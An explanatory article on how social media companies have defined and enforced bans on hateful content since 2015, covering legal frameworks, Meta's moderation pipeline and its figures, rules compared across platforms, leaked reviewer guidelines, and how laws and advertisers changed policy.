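# How social media companies have removed hateful content since 2015, and what automated detection does in it

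## Who decides what is removed, and the steps a post goes through

Hateful content attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. YouTube calls it hate speech, while X (formerly Twitter) and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, call it hateful conduct. Meta called it hate speech until 2025. All the large platforms forbid it in some form. They enforce the ban through content moderation, which combines software that scans posts, reports from users, and reviewers, mostly employed by contractors, who judge posts against the rules.

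Since about 2015, social media companies have written longer rules and had software do much of the searching for posts that break them. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, too many for a few thousand reviewers to read. Critics complain that platforms take down permitted posts and leave hateful ones up, and a platform can do both on the same day.

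### Illegal, forbidden and merely offensive speech

Illegal speech is speech that a country's law punishes or allows the authorities to suppress, so what counts as illegal varies by country. Forbidden speech breaks a company's own rules, and each large platform applies mostly the same rules worldwide. Merely offensive speech upsets people without breaking a law or a rule.

A post that calls a religious minority vermin breaks Facebook's rules everywhere. Writing it is not a crime in the United States but may be one in Germany, since German hate speech law goes further than American law, according to Cheddar's *Facebook Wants to Be More Transparent With Its Content Policy*. Facebook's rules allow blasphemy, but some countries punish it. Bickert and Sonderby (2015), in *Explaining Our Community Standards and Approach to Government Requests*, gave it as their example of a post that the company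 would block only in the country where it is illegal. In the second half of 2014, Facebook restricted 9,707 items for breaking local law.

A post that swears at the city council and calls its members idiots is offensive but not hateful, because city councillors are not a protected group. Researchers who study hateful content make the same distinction. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, with a separate "offensive" class for profane or aggressive tweets that did not target a protected group. Software often confuses this class with the hateful one because their vocabulary is much the same.

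### Why a private company may remove lawful posts

Users agree to a contract when they open an account. Social Media Collective's *Facebook's improved "Community Standards" still can't resolve the central paradox* (2015) explained that the terms of service set out the rights of both sides and shield the company from liability, while the community guidelines are what people consult when a post troubles them. On this view, a company that deletes a post under its guidelines is enforcing the rules of its own private service.

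American law supports that view. The First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, restrains the government and gives nobody a right to space on a private website. A 2018 article in the Columbia Journalism Review objected that a ban by a company of Facebook's size has nearly as much effect as a ban by a state. Section 230 of the Communications Act, a 1996 provision titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, also protects platforms. It frees them from civil liability when they restrict, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". That protection weakened somewhat in August 2026, when a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not stop a lawsuit from going ahead. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a page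 of posts on the blog Techdirt, called this a serious loss because the law's main benefit had been to end weak cases early.

Texas and Florida passed laws to limit how social media companies moderate. The Texas law, passed in 2021, would have stopped large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. One appeals court held that moderation is not speech and so has no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page, where choosing what to leave out is a form of expression. She listed posts that support Nazi ideology and posts that espouse racism among those that Texas would have prevented platforms from disfavouring.

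The Court looked closely only at main feeds, such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages. According to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, a page kept by one of the two trade associations that sued, the parties in the Texas case were still filing briefs on the law's scope in August 2025.

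European law also lets companies write rules stricter than the criminal code, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to handle illegal content, explain removals, allow appeals and publish figures.

### Enforcement in 2015

In early 2015 the rules were short and the companies waited for complaints. Twitter's rule on abuse had two sentences, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reprinted that February. One banned direct, specific threats of violence, including threats based on race, religion and similar traits, and the other banned targeted abuse or harassment. A tweet that expressed contempt for a whole religion without threatening or singling out anyone did not clearly break either rule. Users said that some reports went unanswered and others took months to resolve. Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, admitted in a leaked memo that the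 company had handled abuse badly for years.

Facebook published a longer version of its content policy in March 2015 but described it as a clarification of existing rules. Enforcement still began when a user clicked "Report", and automated detection came later. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in a November 2018 letter that finding bad posts at scale before users complained had only started to become possible. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published an extract as *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement* (2018).

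### One post, step by step

In an invented example, a man in Cologne writes on Facebook that the members of a local religious minority are vermin and that nobody should rent them a flat. Facebook is a useful case because Meta has to publish EU figures for most of the steps a post goes through. Other large platforms use a broadly similar sequence, though on Reddit the volunteers who run each forum also remove posts.

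Software examines the post as soon as he uploads it. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the tools. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast to be human. Matching finds exact or near copies of posts that Meta has already judged to break the rules. The man typed his own sentence, so there is nothing to match, and the post goes to a classifier. This is a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a rule. If the score is above a threshold, the software removes the post with no human involved. If the score is lower, the software may demote the post (show it to fewer people), queue it for a reviewer, or do nothing.

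Meta has changed what happens to a post with a middling score. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's automated filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, and that the company would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. For hateful content, The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* described the result in July 2026 as a move away from proactive detection, in which software finds posts before any user reports them. A hateful post with a middling score may therefore well stay up until a user reports it.

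A neighbour in the EU who sees the post the next morning can report it as a breach of Facebook's rules or as illegal content. If she reports it as illegal, a person at Meta still checks it against the company's rules first, and considers the law only if the post doesn't break them. Meta removes a post worldwide if it breaks the rules, but blocks it only in the country concerned if it breaks just the law there. In the first half of 2025, EU users sent Meta 286,903 notices about illegal content on Facebook, not counting those about defamation, privacy and intellectual property. Meta removed content under its own rules after 39,239 of them and blocked content under national law after 4,801. Some of the 39,239 must also have concerned illegal posts, but Meta didn't have to decide whether they were illegal because they already broke its rules.

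If a user reports a post for breaking the rules, the report joins a queue for human reviewers. Software ranks the queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. King and Gotimer (2020) wrote in *How We Review Content* that Facebook's reviewers would become less likely to look at lower-severity reports about posts that few people see. A post with a dozen views could therefore wait a long time for a reviewer, or never reach one.

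If the post reaches a reviewer, she may have a tool that highlights slurs common in the region, but it won't help here because the man used none. She has to decide whether "vermin" refers to people because of their religion, and whether he means it or is quoting someone he despises. She then records which rule the post broke, and her label is used to train the classifier. Meta has begun to change who does this part of the work. In March 2026, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, it described a gradual move to "AI-first" enforcement, with people still writing the rules and making the hardest decisions. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that by November employees were telling the *Guardian* that some teams had shrunk to half their former size.

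Either a reviewer or software removes the post. On Facebook in the EU, Meta removed 923,388 items for hateful conduct between January and June 2025, 453,083 of them (49%) by automated means. The automated share was 99% for spam and 11% for violence and incitement, which suggests that hateful content is much harder for software to handle than spam but easier than threats. Demotion was rarer, with 48,115 cases, all but 26 of them automated.

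The man also receives a strike against his account. For most violations, the first strike brings only a warning, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. For strikes two to six, Meta can temporarily block him from features such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops him from posting anything for a day, and the tenth and each later strike stop him for 30 days. Strikes expire after a year, and for most violations Meta does not count a strike if the post was more than 90 days old, according to its *Counting strikes*.

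He learns of all this from a notice that usually appears in his feed when he next logs in. According to Meta's *Taking down violating content*, the company tries to identify the part of the rules he broke, with a short explanation, and in most cases he can ask for another review. Facebook did not allow appeals for posts removed as hate speech until 2018. In the first half of 2025, EU users filed 197,216 complaints about removals for hateful conduct on Facebook, and Meta restored 22,804 items after a complaint, about 12%. If Meta restores the man's post, it also cancels the strike.

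The neighbour can also appeal if Meta leaves the post up. After Meta's own review, either the neighbour or the person who posted may be able to go to the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to re-examine some of its decisions. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a faked video of a British local politician, finding that it contained hate speech against refugees.

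### Two kinds of mistake, and why hateful posts are hard to find

An error at any of these steps can cause over-removal, which means taking down posts that the platform's own rules allow, or under-removal, which means leaving up posts that those rules forbid. If Meta deletes a lawful post that its rules forbid, that is not over-removal, and a user who thinks the post should have stayed up disagrees with the rule itself.

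Two ratios measure these mistakes. For example, a platform might receive 100,000 posts, of which 290 break its rule on hateful content, and remove 300 posts under that rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Allowed by the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 180 | 120 (over-removal) | 300 |
| Left up | 110 (under-removal) | 99,590 | 99,700 |
| Total | 290 | 99,710 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rule:

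precision = rule-breaking posts removed ÷ all posts removed = 180 ÷ 300 = 60%

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed:

recall = rule-breaking posts removed ÷ all rule-breaking posts = 180 ÷ 290 ≈ 62%

Wrongly removing posts lowers precision, and missing posts that should be removed lowers recall. A platform can easily raise precision by removing only the most blatant posts, but recall then falls. Removing every doubtful post has the opposite effect. Both measures also apply to posts that software only flags for a reviewer.

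The removal figures in the table are invented, but the figure of 290 hateful posts is realistic. Tonneau and colleagues drew their sample from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful by the company's own definition. A platform that removed nothing would be right about more than 99.7% of its posts, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The software in the table wrongly removed only about one in 830 permitted posts, but two out of every five removals were mistakes.

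Hateful tweets were a small share of the total, but the same estimate came to roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets a day in the eight languages studied, or about one every two days for a typical user reading a chronological feed. Reviewers have to separate these from a much larger number of insults, jokes and quotations, and even the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. Because hateful tweets are rare, it is also hard for outsiders to check a platform's work. After labelling 540,000 tweets, the researchers still had so few hateful ones that they could detect only large differences in how Twitter treated violent hate and the milder kind.

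## How platform rules define hateful content

The large social media companies all build their hateful content rules around the same four questions, but they define the details differently. A reviewer has to decide whether a post singles people out for a trait the platform protects, whether its words are a kind of attack the platform forbids, whether it targets people or only an idea or institution, and whether an exception lets it stay up.

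Every company's list of protected characteristics includes race, religion, sex or gender, sexual orientation and disability. The lists differ on whether they include immigration status, age, caste or military service. Under YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, shouting at someone that members of a group are "pests" is hateful whether or not that person belongs to the group.

The attacks fall into a few types. Dehumanising comparisons liken people to animals, insects or germs. Calls for harm or exclusion range from hoping that a group catches a disease to refusing its members a job. Claims of inferiority describe a group as stupid or worthless. Slurs are words that inherently insult a group, and stereotypes are accusations that people have long used to justify persecution, such as the claim that Jewish people control the banks. Moderation can fail even in clear cases. Meta left up a Facebook comment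 that called people on the spectrum "a different species of human" until the Oversight Board drew attention to it, then removed it as dehumanising, according to Meta's *Comment targeting people with Down syndrome* (2025).

Most companies allow much harsher attacks on ideas and institutions than on people. X, for example, takes no action on criticism of institutions, practices and ideas. "This church is a fraud" criticises an institution, while "members of this church are frauds" insults people for their religion. The distinction is easy to abuse, because a writer can attack a belief when they mean the people who hold it.

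The rules make exceptions for people who repeat hateful words without meaning them as an attack, such as a victim who posts the message she received, a reporter who quotes a politician, a comedian, or members of a group who use a reclaimed slur among themselves. These exceptions depend on the speaker's intent, which a short post often doesn't show. Software often misclassifies these posts, which causes many of the wrongful removals.

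### Meta's rule

Meta has the most detailed rule of the large companies and applies it on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As of late November 2026, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people for their race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Age counts only when the post mentions it together with one of these. Occupation and other unprotected traits get "some protections" in the same circumstances. Meta protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only against the worst attacks, which it calls Tier 1.

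Tier 1 covers:

- comparisons with insects, with animals that a culture regards as inferior, with bacteria or viruses, or with savages, devils and monsters;
- claims that a group are sexual predators, terrorists or murderers;
- hopes that the group will fall ill, suffer a disaster, have an accident, kill themselves or die;
- stereotypes with a history of intimidation or violence, among them Blackface, Holocaust denial and the claim that Jewish people control the media;
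- mockery of hate crimes and their victims, and of people for having a disease;
- slurs, if the writer uses them to describe or attack people.

Meta's rule on hateful content doesn't protect groups that the writer describes as having committed violent or sexual crimes, or groups that make up less than half of a protected group. A post that calls a gang of murderers from one country "animals" therefore doesn't break the rule, but a post that calls everyone of that nationality "animals" does.

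Tier 2 protects the ten full characteristics but not migrants. It bans calls to exclude a group altogether ("No X allowed!"), deny it political rights, keep it out of jobs, or bar it from places and social services. It also bans insults about character (cowardice, dishonesty, ordinary criminality, promiscuity), intelligence, mental illness, worthlessness, ugliness or dirt. Users may not say that a group makes them vomit or aim certain curses at a group. The Cologne post breaks Tier 1 with the animal comparison "vermin" and Tier 2 with the call not to rent to the minority, and either violation would be enough to remove it.

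Meta adopted much of this wording on 7 January 2025 (Meta, *Posts displaying South Africa apartheid era flag*, 2025) and added several exceptions. Users may now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, which Meta says it allows because of political and religious debate. They may argue that women, or men, should not serve in the military or police or work as teachers, and may say the same about gay people if the argument rests on religious belief. They may also call for excluding one sex or gender from toilets, sports leagues and particular schools. Before the change, Meta gave a narrower example, a women-only breastfeeding group, and required users to make their intent clear.

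Meta's deletions matter as much as its additions, and the page with the rule includes a marked-up comparison of the old and new wording. Meta dropped its bans on statements such as "I hate" or "I don't like" a group, admitting to being a racist, denying that a group exists, calling transgender people "it", and referring to women as household objects. Tier 1 no longer lists comparisons with filth and faeces, which it had treated as dehumanisation, and the closest remaining entry is the Tier 2 insult about dirtiness. "Thieves" moved from Tier 1 to "basic criminality" in Tier 2. These moves make little difference for nationalities, which Tier 2 still protects, but migrants lost protection from these attacks because Tier 2 doesn't cover them.

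Meta's policy page isn't quite consistent. In the introduction, Meta still promises to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the detailed list now includes only expressions suggesting that the target makes people sick. A post saying that its writer despises a religious group would therefore violate the policy as described in the introduction, but apparently not the detailed list.

Meta has kept older exceptions to its rules. It allows slurs and hateful quotations when speakers clearly mean to condemn them, report them or use them about themselves, but may remove them if the intent is unclear. It allows satire that mocks the hateful element or attributes it to someone else in order to criticise that person. It also allows people to curse at a gender after a romantic break-up. *Community Standards* (2026) explains that Meta can also leave up a post that breaks the rules if it is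 newsworthy and in the public interest.

Meta can remove some attacks on ideas, even though its definition of hateful content suggests they are allowed. It may remove an attack on a religion or a practice if the post is likely to help get its followers hurt, threatened or discriminated against in the near future. Meta treats elections, armed conflict and recent violence against the group as signs of this danger. It requires reviewers to have information beyond the post itself before they enforce this rule. Advertisers face stricter rules than ordinary users, as Meta forbids slurs in ads in any context.

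### YouTube, X, TikTok and Reddit

The other four companies write shorter rules. X attached its full policy to its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), a filing that state law required. Reddit puts the ban in the first rule of its content policy and explains it on a help page, *Promoting Hate Based on Identity or Vulnerability*. TikTok (2024) has a section on hate speech in its Community Guidelines.

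| | Traits covered | Attacks covered | Exceptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Race, ethnicity, caste, nationality and immigration status; religion; sex, gender and sexual orientation; disability; age; military veterans; victims of major violent events, and their relatives | Encouraging violence or hatred; dehumanising; hateful slurs and stereotypes; claims of inferiority; supremacist propaganda; conspiracy claims about a group; denying or minimising a well-documented atrocity | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, including condemnation and satire; public interest, such as campaign speeches | Removal; usually a warning first, then strikes; three strikes in 90 days can end a channel |
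| X | Race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religious affiliation, age, disability, serious disease | Harassing references to genocide or lynching; spreading fear; inciting harassment or discrimination; repeated slurs and tropes; dehumanising; hateful images | Reclaimed terms used by consent; some political commentary and boycott calls; public interest | Often reduced visibility; forced deletion and a read-only period; suspension for hateful profiles |
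| TikTok | Race, ethnicity, tribe, caste, national origin and immigration status; religion; sex, gender, gender identity and sexual orientation; disability and serious disease; some protection for age | Explicit or implicit attacks on a protected group; promoting hateful ideologies | Documentary, educational, medical and scientific, artistic and satirical material; counterspeech | Removal; bans for one severe violation, repeated violations or accounts focused on hate speech; no recommendation of posts that demean a group indirectly |
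| Reddit | Race, colour, religion, national origin, ethnicity, immigration status, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, pregnancy, disability; victims of a major violent event and their families | Inciting violence or promoting hate, for example by calling a racial minority subhuman | None listed in the hate rule | Removal, warnings, suspension; restriction or ban of a whole forum |

TikTok has revised its rule since the versions used in the table. The trait list comes from TikTok's 2023 filing defining hate speech for California, and the exceptions come from its *Enforcement* (2024). TikTok (2025) announced a rewritten edition in August 2025, and it took effect on 13 September. Its summary still banned attacks on people for protected attributes like race, religion and gender, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. TikTok then announced another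 replacement for 24 September 2026, according to the tracker page *Community Guidelines* (2026).

X differs from other platforms in its penalties. If a user aims a slur at somebody once, in what X calls moderate, isolated usage, the company may only hide the post from search and timelines, leaving it on the author's profile. It may require deletion if the abuse is severe or repetitive. YouTube removes videos that break its rule and, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, recommends videos less if they come close to breaking it. Channels that repeatedly come close lose the right to earn money from ads.

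X is also stricter about some parts of its platform than others. Users may not put hateful symbols such as the swastika in a profile picture or a live video, but may post them elsewhere if they mark them as sensitive. X's *Abusive profile information* prohibits slurs and dehumanising language in usernames and profile texts but does not list ordinary insults. In an earlier edition of its *California Terms of Service Report*, X told the state that its terms of service did not define "hate speech" or "racism", and pointed to its policies on hateful conduct and abuse.

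YouTube gives the most examples of exceptions. Its *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* allows a film about the Second World War to include speeches by Nazi leaders if it gives historical context and doesn't aim to support their views. It also allows a comedy roast to include slurs if the target is visibly a willing participant. YouTube requires the context to be in the video's images or sound and doesn't accept a disclaimer in the title or description, so a critical title isn't enough when someone re-uploads a hateful speech to condemn it.

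Reddit's rule focuses on protecting "marginalized or vulnerable" groups, while Meta's protects people of any race or sex. The 2020 version of Reddit's help page excluded groups in the majority, but Reddit later removed that line. The page still excludes people who promote hate or who disguise it as a complaint of discrimination. Volunteer moderators can also ban far more in their own forums than Reddit does across the site.

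### One post about migrants on Facebook and YouTube

Suppose a woman writes in a Facebook post and a YouTube comment, "Migrants are dumber than we are and don't belong in our schools."

Facebook's public rules allow a post that insults migrants' intelligence and says they should be kept out of schools. The rules protect migrants only from Tier 1 attacks, such as comparing them to animals or germs, calling them murderers or wishing them dead. Insults about intelligence and calls to keep people out of schools are in Tier 2.

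YouTube gives immigration status the same protection as race and religion. It forbids calling a protected group less intelligent than another, and its examples of forbidden speech include a sentence saying that a member of a protected group shouldn't be educated in schools, so the comment should be removed under its rules. TikTok and Reddit also name immigration status. X does not, so a reviewer there would need some reason to treat a comment about "migrants" as an attack on a nationality or an ethnic group.

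Small changes in wording can change the result on Facebook. If the woman writes "Syrians" instead of "migrants", she attacks a national origin, which violates Tier 2, and Meta should remove the post. Meta should also remove "migrants are cockroaches" and "migrants are murderers", which violate Tier 1. It allows "migrants are thieves", which would have violated Tier 1 before January 2025. Meta also says that it sometimes treats a word as a proxy for a protected characteristic where local people use it that way. If everyone in a town takes "migrants" to mean one ethnic group, the woman's original sentence might be a violation there, but a reviewer in another country would be unlikely to know that.

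Meta and YouTube treat insults differently, but both would probably allow a bare demand to close the border. Meta expressly permits criticism of immigration policy, and YouTube's list of attacks doesn't include such a demand unless its purpose is to incite hatred.

### The instructions that reviewers follow

Besides the public rules, companies give reviewers training slides, definitions and lists of sample sentences, because someone judging hundreds of posts a day needs to know how to handle a particular phrase. One reason to keep some of this material private is that people could use a published list of permitted insults to insult others without penalty. But when it is private, users can't tell which rule a company has applied to them.

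In June 2017, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Facebook's Secret Censorship Rules Protect White Men from Hate Speech But Not Black Children*, by Julia Angwin and Hannes Grassegger. The article drew on internal Facebook documents, including a training slide with a quiz on which of three groups Facebook protected. The options were female drivers, black children and white men, and the correct answer was white men.

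Facebook had reached this answer by a simple piece of logic. It kept a list of protected categories, including race, sex, religion and national origin, and a list of unprotected ones, including age, occupation and political ideology. When a post described a group by two traits, Facebook protected the group only if both traits were on the protected list:

protected (A and B) = protected (A) AND protected (B)

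| Group | Traits | Facebook in 2017 | Meta's present public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race and sex | Protected | Protected |
| Black children | Race and age | Not protected | Protected, because age counts alongside race |
| Female drivers | Sex and occupation | Not protected | Some protection, because occupation can count alongside sex |

Facebook's rule protected a group only if every trait used to describe it was on a list of protected traits. Facebook would have removed an attack on black people but kept the same attack on black children, even though they are a subset of black people, because age was not on the list. White men were protected because race and sex both were.

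After a terrorist attack in London, the American congressman Clay Higgins wrote a Facebook post calling for "radicalized" Muslims to be killed. Facebook left the post up because he had named only a subset of Muslims. The company removed a post by the activist Didi Delgado that said all white people are racist, because it applied to a whole race, and disabled her account for a week. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that such rules would protect the people who least needed protection. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, replied that rules for a worldwide community don't always produce perfect outcomes.

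The subset rule was somewhat useful because it let people condemn terrorists who belong to a religion without Facebook treating it as an attack on the religion. But it also allowed attacks on children and drivers in protected groups. Meta's current policy instead explicitly denies protection to groups that the writer describes as violent or sexual criminals.

Facebook's public standards in 2017 did not mention any of this. They banned attacks on people for their race, so a reader would reasonably have assumed that they protected black children. The internal documents also gave migrants only partial protection, with distinctions that users were unlikely to guess. For example, people could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because Facebook considered only the noun dehumanising.

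In April 2018 Facebook published a much longer version of its standards, based on the guidelines its reviewers had been using. In slides about its rules on human exploitation, Facebook (2018) considered leaving the public policy unchanged and giving reviewers fuller operational guidelines, but rejected the idea because it would create a "disconnect" between the two and undermine its efforts at transparency.

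Meta still kept some definitions private. In a case about its bullying rule, the Oversight Board quoted internal guidance that defined "mocking" as an attempt to joke about, laugh at or degrade someone or something. Meta also forbids mocking the victims of hate crimes, but its public hateful conduct rule doesn't define the word. The Board can make some of this guidance public by quoting it, or it can recommend that Meta publish it, as it did for the definition of a minor public figure. It has also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from both the public rule and the internal guidance. Meta said it would consider changing its terminology, according to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, but the word was still in the public text in November 2026.

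New leaks followed Meta's January 2025 rewrite of its rules. That month, Sam Biddle of the news site The Intercept reported in *Leaked Meta Rules* on training materials he had obtained, in which Meta told reviewers to allow sample sentences such as "Gays are freaks", "Trans people are immoral", "Mexican immigrants are trash!" and one that used an obscenity and called immigrants grubby and filthy.

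The public rules explain some of these examples. Insults about dirt fall under Tier 2, which doesn't protect immigrants, and "freaks" fits the new permission to call people abnormal for their sexual orientation. "Mexican immigrants are trash!" is harder to explain, because Mexicans are fully protected by national origin and calling them worthless is a Tier 2 insult. The sentence could be acceptable only if reviewers treat Mexican immigrants primarily as immigrants, so that the less protected trait decides the status of the whole group. That looks a lot like the logic of 2017. The old distinction between the noun "filth" and the adjective "filthy" had also gone, since "trash" is a noun.

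The public text gives even less support for leaving up "Trans people are immoral", which Meta's training materials allow. Gender identity is a full protected characteristic, and Tier 2 covers insults about character, including sexual immorality. The closest support for allowing the post is a passage in the introduction where Meta makes room for insulting language in discussions of transgender rights, but the detailed exception covers only claims of mental illness or abnormality. A researcher working from the public page could well count leaving the post up as under-removal, while a Meta auditor with the training materials would count it as correct.

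Outsiders know less about the other companies' instructions. According to X's *Singapore Online Safety Report* (2025), the company gives its moderators operational guidance through regularly updated training materials. TikTok has said that it improved the guidance and training for both its moderators and its software. Users of either platform who want to know why a post was removed have to rely on the published policy and whatever reason the company gives in its notice.

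## How laws, advertisers and politics changed the rules, 2015 to 2026

Little of the wording in today's rules existed in early 2015. Over the next five years the companies kept adding bans, usually after an attack, a protest or a long campaign had made the old rule hard to defend. X began cutting back its rules after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and Meta did the same in January 2025. Meanwhile, European governments passed laws requiring platforms to deal with illegal posts, and since 2025 the American government has pushed the companies to remove less.

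### Wider bans, 2015 to 2020

In the summer of 2015 Reddit had no written ban on hateful content, and several of its forums existed to abuse black people. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil rights group, had campaigned against them for months. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, first planned only to "quarantine" such forums by making visitors verify an email address, according to SPLC's *Reddit Shuts Down Some Racist, Anti-Semitic Web Forums*. On 5 August he banned a handful of them instead. He announced that these forums existed only to annoy other users and kept the company from improving the site (Fortune, 2015). "We didn't ban them for being racist," he wrote in a comment that the technology blogger Gruber (2015) reprinted, explaining that they took up too much staff time and made it harder to recruit. Gruber concluded that Reddit would go on hosting racist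 forums as long as they made no trouble.

Twitter announced a ban on "hateful conduct" at the end of December 2015, in *Fighting abuse to protect freedom of expression*. Users could no longer threaten people or incite harm against them for traits such as race, religion, gender identity or disability, and Twitter could lock or permanently suspend offenders' accounts. The German broadcaster DW reported that politicians had been accusing social networks of letting extremists recruit. Twitter also banned the promotion of terrorism in the same rewrite. EFF, the digital rights group, pointed out that some of the language was already on Twitter's help pages. It objected that Twitter had not defined terrorism, and that a private company would now decide in hundreds of countries which speech was hateful and which challenged the powerful. On 31 December Twitter suspended Iyad Al-Baghdadi, a human rights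 activist based in Norway, shortly after two news articles had confused him with the leader of Islamic State.

YouTube first tightened its rules substantially after an advertiser boycott. In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos, and several large companies and the British government suspended their advertising. YouTube then raised its standards for videos that carry ads. That year it also limited recommendations, comments and sharing for videos with supremacist content, and reported that this cut their views by 80% on average.

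Facebook had long banned white supremacy but allowed praise of white nationalism and white separatism, reasoning that nationalism and separatism also include American pride and the Basque independence movement. Facebook's *Standing Against Hate* (2019), published on 27 March, extended the ban to both, because experts on race relations had told the company that white nationalism could not be separated from white supremacy and organised hate groups. Twelve days earlier, a gunman had attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings on Facebook. Abril (2019), in *5 Things to Know About Facebook's New Ban on White Nationalism*, described the criticism that followed. The attack may have hurried the decision, but Facebook said it had already been talking with experts for three months.

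On 5 June 2019, YouTube announced in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* that it was banning videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, segregation or exclusion. A video had to make the claim for that purpose to break the rule, although YouTube treated the glorification of Nazi ideology as discriminatory in itself. The company also banned denial of well-documented violence such as the Holocaust and the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Abril (2019), in *YouTube Finally Bans Supremacist Videos After 14 Years. What Took So Long?*, noted that the ban came 14 years into the site's life.

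The pressure on Facebook and Reddit peaked in the summer of 2020. In May a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a black man, and protests spread across the United States. On 17 June a coalition of civil rights organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. More than 1,000 advertisers joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever said it would stop advertising there. The same day Zuckerberg announced a ban on ads claiming that people of a particular race, religion or immigration status threaten the safety, health or survival of others.

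The boycott cost Facebook little money. Most of its income came from millions of small advertisers, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2020 was 22% higher than a year earlier. If the campaign changed Facebook's rules, it probably did so through bad publicity.

Reddit rewrote its policy on 29 June 2020. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* reports that Steve Huffman, the chief executive, admitted the rules on hate had been "implicit". Under the new first rule, which SiliconANGLE (2020) reprinted, Reddit would ban communities and people that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability". It closed about 2,000 forums that day, most of them inactive. The best known was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. In a post quoted by Vanian (2020), the company said the forum's moderators had refused to meet basic expectations. Huffman said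 in Axios' *Reddit bans The_Donald forum as part of major hate speech purge* (2020) that Reddit had tried for years to avoid a ban. In 2015 he had treated racist forums as a nuisance to the staff, but now he spoke of a conflict with the company's values.

On 12 October 2020 Facebook banned posts that deny or distort the Holocaust, more than a year after YouTube's ban. Zuckerberg had defended leaving such posts up in 2018, saying that good speech was often the best answer to offensive speech, according to Axios' *Facebook to ban white nationalist and separatist content* (2019). Removing groups devoted to Holocaust denial had been one of the demands of the 2020 boycott. A Jewish organisation had also posted a video of a survivor appealing to Zuckerberg every day for 75 days, according to PBS. In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*, Bickert (2020) explained the ban by citing rising antisemitism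 worldwide and a recent survey in which almost a quarter of American adults under 40 thought the Holocaust was a myth or an exaggeration, or weren't sure. Twitter said the same month that it would also remove attempts to deny or diminish the Holocaust, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

### What European laws demand

None of these bans depended on a law. In Europe, governments also wanted the companies to apply the criminal code, and for some years tried to achieve this by agreement.

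In May 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed a voluntary code of conduct with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove any illegal content. They would check a post against their own rules first and against national law only where necessary, the same order Meta uses today. TikTok joined in 2020, according to the Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. Reddit is not listed among the signatories. The code carried no fines, but organisations across the EU tested whether the companies kept their promises by reporting posts and counting the responses.

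Illegal hate speech is narrower than what the platforms forbid. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. It leaves out sexual orientation, gender identity and disability, which only some countries have added. A more recent directive also criminalises online incitement on grounds of gender. The European Commission has proposed making hate speech in general an EU crime, but every member state would have to agree (*Commission welcomes the integration of the revised Code of conduct*, 2025).

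Germany's government decided that promises were not enough. In a government test published in March 2017, YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, that June. The law listed existing offences, including incitement to hatred and Holocaust denial, without making any new kind of speech illegal. Networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts generally within seven days. A company could be fined up to €50 million for running a deficient system, but not for a single wrong decision. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months.

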